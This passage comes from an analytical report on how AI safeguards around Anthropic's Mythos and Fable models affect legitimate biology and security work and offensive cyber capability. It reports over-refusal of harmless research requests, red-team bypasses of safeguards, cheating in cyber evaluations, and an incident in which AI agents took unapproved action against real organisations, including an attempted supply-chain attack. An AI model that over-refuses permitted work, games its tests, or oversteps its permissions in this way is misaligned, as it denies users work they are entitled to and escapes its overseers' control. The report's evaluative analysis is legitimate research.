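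Cisco has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells security products and data-centre equipment, and Talos advises customers to consider running AI on hardware they control. Cisco is also a Glasswing partner, so it has had access to the less restricted model that it says other defenders need.

Talos's argument also has a weakness, because the less the safeguards hinder attackers, the less they should penalize defenders. If open-weight models are good enough to make the safeguards pointless against attackers, defenders can use the same models, and the penalty is mainly the trouble of setting one up. If open-weight models are much worse than Mythos, the penalty is larger, but the safeguards do keep something valuable from attackers. Defenders can still be at a disadvantage when both sides could in principle have the same tool, because a criminal can download whatever works, while a bank's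 security team may need approval, hardware and specialists before it can run a foreign open-weight model.

### How far verification answers the complaint

Anthropic's response is to make fewer mistakes and let more defenders through. Since September, anyone has been able to use Fable to search source code for vulnerabilities, which removed the most obvious obstacle for people who want to check their own software. Fable still blocks them from writing exploits, which hinders defenders too, because a working demonstration is often the quickest way to prove to a busy maintainer that a flaw is real.

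For that kind of work, people can apply for verified access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers introduced in October, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
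| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

This is a large change from April. An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply to use Mythos for defensive work and may get an answer by the end of the week. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants.

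Anthropic's tests suggest that the tiers differ a great deal in practice. On a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, the safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time and stopped Defense Access in 46 of 50 attempts. The safeguards stopped no attempts with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as it did without safeguards. An approved red team therefore seems to lose no capability on this kind of work. The blocked attempts are less worrying for Defense Access because the benchmark measures attacking and that tier is for defence. The benchmark doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt someone analysing malware, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked.

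Freelancers who test their clients' security benefit less from the scheme. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access, and a small firm without an accreditation or a recently credited discovery needs at least two certified testers. Work for clients requires approval separate from the tier. These rules make sense if the aim is to keep criminals from posing as consultants, but they favour established firms over newcomers who may be just as good.

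Defenders also need to be verified before an emergency. A company that has applied in advance and switched the access on can use Mythos as soon as it finds an intruder. One that discovers on a Saturday that its model won't read the malware has to apply and wait for a decision, for which the target is two days. On some cloud services, it then waits about five more working days before Mythos becomes available. Most large companies with security departments will have applied in advance. Small hospitals and local utilities are less likely to have heard of the programme, and they have fewer people who could do the work by hand while they wait.

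## How much legitimate work the safeguards block

Security specialists have mostly complained about blocked work, but biology researchers have begun to measure it. Three studies from 2026 found that AI models refuse anywhere from none to more than 90% of legitimate questions, depending on the model and the kind of question.

None of the figures from these studies are for Fable 5. Many are for Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Those figures still matter to Fable's users because an Opus model that receives a question from Fable can refuse it too.

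### Harmless questions that models refused

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests in May. The requests came in sets of three that asked for the same job on a harmless human protein, a target from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a target from the most tightly regulated germs and toxins. A typical harmless request asked for a small protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs target. Each model received every request five times, and a panel of AI judges decided whether it had refused.

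On the harmless versions, Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 57.9%. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each refused about a third. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%, but none of the other 13 models refused more than 6%.

A model's country of origin did not predict these rates. Kimi refused more than any American model, while DeepSeek V3.2, also Chinese, refused no harmless requests. The test for a difference between countries was weak and could have missed a moderate one, because it included only one European model and the American models varied hugely. The company mattered much more. After adjusting for the task and the danger of the target, Weidener and colleagues estimated that Anthropic models had about 21 times the odds of refusing that other companies' models had. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78 times, but even the low end is a large effect.

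Refusal rates also varied by task. Anthropic's four models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of harmless requests to design an enzyme. Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were harmless. It refused no more of the most dangerous requests than Opus 4.6, which had already refused them all.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) measured how often AI models refused 181 biology questions that their compiler had labelled legitimate. In answers collected from 23 July, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Human reviewers had not yet checked the labels, so a few of the refusals may have been reasonable.

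The 181 questions come from a collection built to study over-refusal, so the result doesn't show that Claude refuses a third of biology questions in general. In another part of the study, Mahato put 107 ordinary research questions to Opus 4.5, and it refused none. The same model refused 21 of the 47 harmless requests from RefusalBench. A biologist who mostly reads papers and interprets figures might never notice the safeguards, while a protein engineer might run into them every day.

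*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models between April and July. Specialists with doctorates wrote 398 dangerous questions that a public model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous questions (96.4%), but it also wrongly refused the largest share of the harmless ones (23.7%). Opus 4.7 wrongly refused about a fifth of the harmless questions, while most of the 52 models wrongly refused less than 2%.

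Many of the harmless questions are deliberately close to dangerous ones, and most of the wrong refusals were on these questions. A random sample of biology questions would probably produce fewer wrong refusals. But the compliance score also understates how much legitimate work is blocked. On 149 questions about research that could be misused, such as general methods for engineering viruses, it counts a refusal as correct even if the person asking is a vaccine researcher. Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should get answers to these questions.

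### What has changed since the tests

Results like these go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July, only weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions, up from 45.5%, while GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%, down from 67.2%. Opus 4.8's refusal rate barely changed. All four models answered about as many harmless questions as before, so Google seems to have tightened its safeguards without blocking much more ordinary biology. SecureBio, which built the test, reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that scores can change from one day to the next.

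Anthropic loosened Fable's biology safeguards in August, but Fable still handed off requests for molecular design, the work RefusalBench tests. A protein engineer would therefore have noticed little improvement.

Two outside groups tested Fable 5 around its launch. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable handed about 8% of the tasks in its index of economically useful work to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Most economically useful work involves neither subject, so the average can be low even if one profession is almost completely blocked. Both findings also fit Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback.

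Counting refusals of single questions also understates the effect on automated research, in which a model runs a long chain of design and analysis tools. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step ends the whole run. If each of ten steps had a hypothetical, independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of runs would fail. A fallback model reduces these failures by letting the run continue with weaker help, provided it doesn't refuse as well.

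In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, models refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. In most set-ups, more of the refusals came from the AI company's filters than from the model itself.

### What the blocked work can produce

In June Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In one study, the model had standard design tools but no human help. It chose where on each target a drug should attach, ran the tools, recovered from failures, and matched or beat skilled human operators. Nine of the 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates, which Anthropic was still investigating.

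Another test concerned adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Mythos 5 had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished candidates, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. The Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so predicting it is still some way from designing a working therapy. Anthropic cites the result both as a promising sign for medicine and as a reason for the block, since the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

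Neither result compares the unrestricted model with what a blocked user gets instead. The best evidence for that comparison comes from laboratory results in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which was Fable 5's fallback at launch, each designed small proteins to bind to a range of targets. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. When the models worked on all the targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's. In a typical human-led campaign, 10 to 15% of designs bind.

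On this task, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was about 15% less productive than the withheld model, Mythos Preview, and both were well ahead of normal practice. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on one target where Mythos Preview failed, a protein called TNFα that some of the world's most successful drugs block. This is good evidence that the gap between the models is narrow.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, with 35.1% of its designs binding, but Anthropic tried Opus 4.8 that way on only three targets. The gap may be wider under those conditions, which are closer to how protein engineers normally work. An ordinary customer may also get less from Opus than Anthropic's researchers did, since the four Claude models in RefusalBench together refused about a third of harmless requests for this kind of design.

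Faster design does not bring a drug to patients ten times sooner, either. Suppose design takes six months of a ten-year programme. A tenfold speed-up saves a little over five months, and the trials take as long as before. (Both durations are invented.)

### Who could use it

Anthropic's scientists had this help by June, when almost no outside biologists did. On 18 August the company still only hoped to launch an access programme for scientists, and when it announced Fable 5.1 in September, it expected to open enrolment "soon". According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. So for nearly three months at least, Anthropic was looking into drug candidates with a tool that most drug companies could not use. This probably gave it little commercial power, since it published its prompts and laboratory data in August and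 a candidate is still far from being a medicine. With a longer delay or a larger lead, a drug company would have good reason to object.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Independent scientists and small laboratories without such an agreement still face that friction.

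Verified access is also worth more to a rich laboratory. In Anthropic's protein campaign, a model working on all the targets at once could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $37,500. A pharmaceutical company could easily afford this, but many university groups could not spend that much on one experiment.

The safeguards leave plenty of valuable laboratory work open to everyone. Anthropic gave Opus 5, a public model, the raw instrument files from a routine chemical quality check. Within 23 minutes, it calculated the compound's purity as 96.4%, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. The laboratory's finished report took four days, though most of that was probably waiting time.

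### A rough estimate of the cost

Someone who accepts all of this could still argue that the gap is economically trivial because biomedical research and cybersecurity are a small part of the economy. The estimate below, which is this report's own, tests that argument. It multiplies the two fields' share of the world economy by the share of their work that safeguards block, and then by the saving people lose on blocked work when they use the fallback model.

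The world spent about $268 billion on biomedical research in 2012, according to a count in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, or roughly 0.36% of the world economy that year. The research firm Gartner forecast $213 billion of spending on information security for 2025, or about 0.18%. The two shares add up to about half a per cent.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Both fields as a share of the world economy | 0.5% | 0.5% |
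| Share of that work blocked | 5% | 33% |
| Saving lost on blocked work | 15% | 90% |
| Annual loss as a share of the world economy | about 0.004% | about 0.15% |
| Annual loss in a $117 trillion economy | about $4 billion | about $170 billion |

The low case assumes that safeguards block one-twentieth of the work. This is a little less than the lowest refusal rate LatchBio found, because much research money goes on trials, equipment and other things that involve no AI model. The 15% comes from the protein results, where a laboratory using Mythos Preview would have needed about 15% fewer designs to get the same number that bind. The high case applies Opus 4.8's refusal rate on Mahato's questions to every dollar spent. It also assumes that the unrestricted model does all blocked work ten times as fast and that the fallback model saves nothing. No comparable study covers cybersecurity, so both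 cases apply the biology figures to it.

If the world economy grows by 3% a year, the loss equals about half a day of growth in the low case and about two and a half weeks in the high case. The true figure is probably much closer to the low case, because designing a protein faster does not make a clinical trial ten times as fast, and because Opus is far better than no help. On these numbers, the blocks will not determine which countries are rich.

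The estimate counts only the extra cost of work that people do anyway. It leaves out the value of medicines that nobody develops because the research is too slow, and the damage from break-ins that a better-equipped defender would have stopped. Either could far exceed the research or security budget involved. A worldwide total is also a poor guide to the effect on any one company. Four billion dollars is tiny relative to the world economy, but a drug company might lose a valuable patent because its rival got verified access six months earlier.

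### When another company will answer

A scientist whom Claude turns away can try another company's model, and the studies suggest that this will often work. Gemini 3.5 Flash and o4-mini answered every question on the list, while Opus 4.8 refused a third. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions that BioTIER says models should refuse, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

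Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between different firms' models, said that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A company that blocks more than its competitors therefore loses some of its customers' work to them, and the people it has verified gain less of an advantage than its own refusal rate suggests.

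How exclusive one company's block makes access depends on how good the answers from other companies' models are. Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model gave the substance of what a user had asked for, but didn't check whether it was right. Almost any current model can answer a routine question about a laboratory method, so one company's block doesn't make access exclusive. On the hardest problems, such as the shell prediction where Mythos 5 beat specialised tools, a permissive model may accept the request but be unable to solve the problem. Access to that help stays exclusive until a less cautious company has an equally good model.

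Common standards could also make access exclusive again. Marshall and colleagues would like developers to agree on a minimum set of questions that every model refuses, so that a malicious user gains nothing by trying other models. If the set covered only their most dangerous category, which includes ways of obtaining live pathogens and evading the screening of DNA orders, few legitimate scientists would lose much. If companies instead agreed to block as much as Fable's launch safeguards did, a refused researcher couldn't turn to another company's model, and verified access would become much more valuable.

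### What would settle the size of the loss

A refusal rate doesn't show how much value is lost, because it counts a homework question the same as work on a promising drug target. To measure the loss, Anthropic could draw a random sample of blocked requests and have outside specialists pick out the legitimate ones. They would complete each task twice, once with the fallback model and once with the unrestricted one, and record the difference in time and quality. Multiplying that difference by what the work is worth to the customer would give a loss per request, and adding up the losses would replace most of the guesswork in the estimate above. The sample should cover whole projects, because a single refusal can stop a week of automated work.

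Anthropic already has much of the data needed to measure this. Since June it has kept traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to identify harmless requests that its classifiers block. But from September, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without any retention, so the records can miss their requests, and these customers may include companies with some of the most valuable research. Anthropic would also have to interview scientists who have given up on Fable, since they no longer send it requests to block. For cybersecurity, someone would first have to build an equivalent of RefusalBench and give every major company's model the same harmless security tasks.

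## What the unrestricted model adds in cyberattack

Nobody has properly measured how much harmless security work the safeguards block, but several groups have measured how well Anthropic's models attack computers with the safeguards off. Whether that ability shifts power depends partly on how far the unrestricted model is ahead of what a rival could use instead, and partly on whether better hacking gives anyone lasting power. Political scientists were arguing about that second question long before Mythos existed.

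The evidence so far suggests that the unrestricted model has a large lead in writing exploits and a much smaller one in finding flaws. A state could use that lead to steal a great many secrets and perhaps do some damage, but it would probably struggle to coerce another government.

### With and without the safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it ran the model on hacking tests with the safeguards on, and Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks. This result is strong but limited, because Anthropic had set Fable 5 to block requests outright instead of falling back to Opus 4.8 as usual, and nobody in the test was trying to get round the safeguards.

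In other tests, which Anthropic describes in the models' system card, people did try to get around the safeguards. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with more than half with Opus 4.8. Testers from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get a complete long attack. So in June a skilled and patient person could get some forbidden help from Fable 5, but hardly a dependable hacking tool.

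The bypass that led to the export-control order gave an attacker even less. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the demonstration it reviewed identified a small number of minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that other models could match the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic did not explain in either post how much direction the other models got, and a flaw is easier to find when the person asking knows it is there. Still, the bypass is poor evidence about what Mythos can do, because it did not unlock the abilities that the safeguards mainly exist to withhold.

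A better guide is the comparison between Mythos 5 and the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The system card gives these scores, with Mythos 5 running without safeguards:

| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Crash fully patched software, with no hints about the flaw | 80.0% | 61.5% |
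| OSS-Fuzz | Gain at least some control over the software's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine (share of milestones) | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Write a complete working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about six points when the task is only to reproduce a flaw, but it succeeds about ten times as often when the task is to write a complete exploit. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22. Opus 4.8 often got partway but didn't finish. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a success there would not by itself take over anyone's computer.

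Later models showed the same pattern. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at identifying flaws but far worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. It then reported that Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost every hacking test. Opus 4.8 was still the fallback for hacking in November, so the gap between the fallback and Mythos has probably grown.

Epoch AI's independent review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

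Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos adds in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI suspects that Mythos's real advantage in this work is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That would help attackers too, because they also waste time on false alarms.

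### How much 152 more flaws are worth

In November Anthropic published results on 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. Mythos therefore missed about 190 and Opus about 342.

The difference is about 152 flaws. Anthropic could truthfully call this 10% more flaws found (152 on top of 1,487) or 44% fewer missed (152 out of 342). The better description depends on what the user is trying to do.

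An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a target's software has three flaws like those in the benchmark, and a model's chance of finding one doesn't depend on whether it finds the others. Opus 5.5 would find at least one of them 99.3% of the time and Mythos 5.2 99.9% of the time, so even "10% better" greatly exaggerates how much more Mythos 5.2 would help this attacker.

A defender needs to find all three flaws, which Opus 5.5 would do 54% of the time and Mythos 5.2 72% of the time. If the software had 20 such flaws, the chances of finding them all would fall to about 2% and 11%. The number of misses therefore matters most to a defender, though even Mythos would usually miss at least one flaw in a large program.

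If the defender has already scanned the software with Opus 5.5 and fixed everything it found, an attacker who also has Opus 5.5 is looking for flaws that the same model missed. An attacker with Mythos 5.2 could find at least 152 of the 342 remaining flaws. So as defenders get better at using public models, a slightly better private model becomes more valuable for attack.

Some evidence suggests that such leftover flaws exist. A security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Firefox, even though Mozilla had been using Claude models to remove bugs from the browser all year.

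Because the flaws were public, the models' training data may have described some of them, which would raise the scores and could hide part of the gap. The benchmark also measures a skill that Fable's safeguards have restricted much less since September, so a public user can probably find many of the extra 152 flaws, though not turn them into attacks.

### What rivals can use instead

UK AISI has tested many companies' models on the same simulated attacks, and its results are the best comparison of what else an attacker could use.

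UK AISI's main test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos 5 also succeeded in six of ten.

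OpenAI was not far behind by this measure, but the gap was larger in writing exploits. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 reached an average of 4.4 of the 16 milestones toward full control, while Mythos 5 reached nearly 11.

In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the leading American models:

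| Result | Leading US models, safeguards disabled | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | 20 of 41, on average | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off safeguards on those four models that ordinary customers face, so a foreign intelligence service that buys a normal subscription does not get the models as they were tested.

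A bank with verified access to OpenAI's models would gain modestly from Mythos. A criminal gang that relies on open-weight models was much further behind Mythos in July, especially at using a flaw to take control of a machine.

All these tests make the attacker's job easier than it often is in practice. In The Last Ones, the model starts inside the network and nobody responds to alarms. UK AISI also built a version with basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 in that version, which no model had completed at the time of the test. UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once somebody had got it inside. Plenty of real companies have networks like that, but a foreign ministry with its own security team probably doesn't.

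UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* notes that the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the successes behind the scores may owe more to shortcuts than to hacking skill.

### Small models and Mythos's famous finds

The best-known attempt to show that Mythos is less exceptional than claimed came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the piece of the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of Mythos's most celebrated discoveries, a 17-year-old flaw. All eight recognised the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model recovered the full explanation.

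Fort had picked out the relevant code for these models and explained where its data came from. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such detailed hints remove much of the difficulty. FreeBSD's core has millions of lines of code, and in a real search no one knows at the start which few dozen matter.

A reader found that one of the models still reported a flaw when given the repaired code. Fort then tested six models three times each on both the flawed and the repaired code. All six found the real flaw every time, but five also reported a flaw in the repaired code at least once. Anthropic counts this sort of unreliability against a tool in its draft scale for jailbreaks, because an attacker who has to sort good results from bad needs the expertise that the tool was meant to replace.

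Fort answered part of the objection with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A simple program gave a small model one whole file at a time, with no hint about where in the file to look. One open-weight model found the famous FreeBSD flaw in its 1,653-line file in all three runs, and another found it in only one. Most of the models now also classified the repaired version as safe.

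He then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code with one of OpenAI's smallest models. The scan produced hundreds of possible flaws, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with help from coding assistants. Some were real, including a memory flaw that had apparently been there for about 26 years. All the experiments together cost less than $100 in model use. This is good evidence that cheap models can find serious flaws without being directed to them, provided somebody competent checks the results.

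Others have also tried to repeat the finds. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's program with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. At first both seemed to miss the famous flaw, which fits Fort's finding that small models can catch it in one run and miss it in the next. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a separate attempt by the security company Vidoc with two stronger public models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

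Fort accepts that Mythos can do a good deal that his experiments don't reproduce. He tuned the program for memory errors in particular programming languages, and he thinks it would miss most of the harder flaws that AISLE has found in the encryption software OpenSSL. He also says he hasn't shown small models finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack on their own. When he asked them to solve the hardest practical problem in the FreeBSD attack, they offered plausible ideas that he didn't test. Kimi K3, a much newer model, couldn't achieve full code execution on any ExploitBench task. So the sceptics are largely right that the ability to find flaws is common, but they haven't shown that the ability to write exploits is equally common.

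### Why better hacking may not bring power

Having the best hacker helps someone gain power only if hacking can achieve what they want. Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that it usually achieves less than people expect. Hackers have to secretly turn someone else's system against its owner, so Maschmeyer thinks they face a trade-off between speed, intensity (how much damage they do) and control over the effects. Improving one tends to reduce the others.

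A hacker who wants to cut off a city's electricity must first learn, without being noticed, how an unfamiliar control system works, which takes time. If the hacker rushes, mistakes become more likely and the defenders may discover the operation. If the hacker aims for a larger effect, the attack may fail or spread to the wrong victims.

Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, but only for a few hours and after long preparation. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did far more damage, which the White House put at about $10 billion. But its makers lost control of it, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

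Coercion is harder still, because the victim has to do something for the attacker. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan write in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that the victim must understand the demand, believe the threat, and expect the harm to stop if it gives in. Hackers have trouble meeting each of these conditions, not least because they usually hide who they are.

The historical record mostly supports the sceptics. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied 192 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 for their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018). Only about one in twenty produced a concession, and governments generally combined those operations with other kinds of pressure.

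But a state can gain power without winning concessions. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states mostly use hacking to take what they want directly. A country that steals industrial designs for ten years may become much stronger, even if no single theft looks like an act of war and nobody gives in to a threat. This seems to describe what intelligence agencies do better than the coercion model does, and it implies that a steady supply of working exploits is more valuable than that model suggests.

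### What automation changes

Maschmeyer's trade-off partly reflects how long skilled people take to study a system and write tools for it. Models can do some of that work very cheaply. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one full-length attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 cost twice as much per unit of text at launch, so a similar attempt would cost about $170. If six attempts in ten succeed, each completed attack would cost less than $300, compared with about 20 hours of an expert's time.

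At that price, an agency could attack many more poorly defended networks than its staff could handle, and each additional attack would add less time. Automation helps less with attacks on a particular power station, where the attacker has to understand unusual equipment. In UK AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in none.

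Control over a model may get worse without safeguards. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. The institute had given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, much as an attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means reaching victims by tampering with something they rely on, such as a software package. In separate simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models.

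Such behaviour would alarm a spy agency that wants to break into one ministry's network unnoticed, because an agent that also attacks a software supplier might expose the whole operation or harm an ally. The agency could supervise each agent closely, but then it would lose some of the speed that made automation attractive. So Maschmeyer's trade-off probably still holds, although an attacker with Mythos can get more speed for the same loss of control than one without it.

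Automation can also make coercive threats easier to believe. If a government has only one way into a rival's banking system, it can't prove this without risking losing it. If it has 100, it can reveal one and still have 99. However, the rival can then search for the others, perhaps with a similar model, and it has no more reason than before to trust that the attacks will stop once it gives in.

### What evidence would settle the question

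An unrestricted model most plausibly adds power now when it is used for espionage, which can succeed without the victim agreeing to anything or even knowing about the theft. Hackers widely believed to be working for China stole the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, in a breach that became public in 2015. The United States could improve its security afterwards, but it couldn't get the records back.

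The best evidence of what Mythos adds to espionage would be an intelligence agency's own records. They would show how many foreign networks a team of a given size entered before and after it got the model, how long the team stayed in them, and whether anything it stole changed a decision. Outsiders will probably not see such records for decades. In the meantime, security companies could track how often intruders use previously unknown flaws. If such use rose among hackers from countries with privileged access to the model well before it rose elsewhere, that would suggest the access matters. This evidence would be imperfect because it would miss the most successful intrusions, which go undetected.

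The case for a large advantage is weaker for disruption, which means stopping a system from working. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019) that cyberattacks early in the war in eastern Ukraine had little visible effect on the fighting. Those attacks were carried out by human hackers with limited time, so a large automated campaign might do better. Useful tests would include people defending the network, realistic industrial equipment and a penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI says it is working on tests with active defences.

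In real attacks, how long services stay down would be a more useful measure than how many networks attackers enter. Losing access to records for two hours disrupts a hospital briefly, but losing it for three weeks may force the hospital to turn patients away. The sceptics would have to revise their view if attackers used models like Mythos to cause several three-week outages at once and victims could not recover faster with the help of AI.

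Evidence that hacking can coerce governments would be cases where a government changed its policy after a hacking threat and no sanctions, troops or other pressure could explain the change. Criminals already coerce companies with ransomware, but they ask for money and have a commercial reason to restore the data of victims who pay. A government that wants another country to give up territory is asking for far more, and its promises are harder to believe.

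It could take years to notice a change, since *Cyber Strategy* lists about 13 operations a year. If automation doubled the share that produced a concession from one in twenty to one in ten, researchers would see fewer than one extra concession a year. One clear case of a capable government giving up something important because of a hacking threat alone would be more informative than several years of averages.

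## What the withheld biology is worth, and to whom

A government can't limit the harm from a contagious disease to one rival, as it can with stolen secrets, because a virus that spreads well enough to cripple an enemy will probably spread to the government's own people too. Fable's biology safeguards may therefore withhold something that most governments and companies could not turn into power, but that could help a small group kill far more people than it otherwise would.

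### Why a plague is a poor weapon for a strong state

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon said their consequences were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argued in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) that biological weapons make a poor deterrent because their effects are uncertain and they work best against an unsuspecting victim. A state that reveals its virus prompts others to develop a vaccine, much as a hacker who reveals a flaw lets the victim fix it.

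An AI company has even less use for such a weapon. The withheld biology could instead give it a lead in designing drugs, a commercial advantage that has so far been modest.

A small group that wants to kill as many people as possible doesn't need a weapon it can aim. With a working pathogen, it could damage every state, but it would not control any of them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, despite having plenty of money and some trained scientists. In 1995 it used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway instead, killing 13 people. A pathogen might have killed many more, but it would not have put the cult in charge of Japan.

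### Why some states might want one anyway

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people to develop them in secret, so its leaders evidently expected them to have some military value. In 2024 the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea still had offensive programmes.

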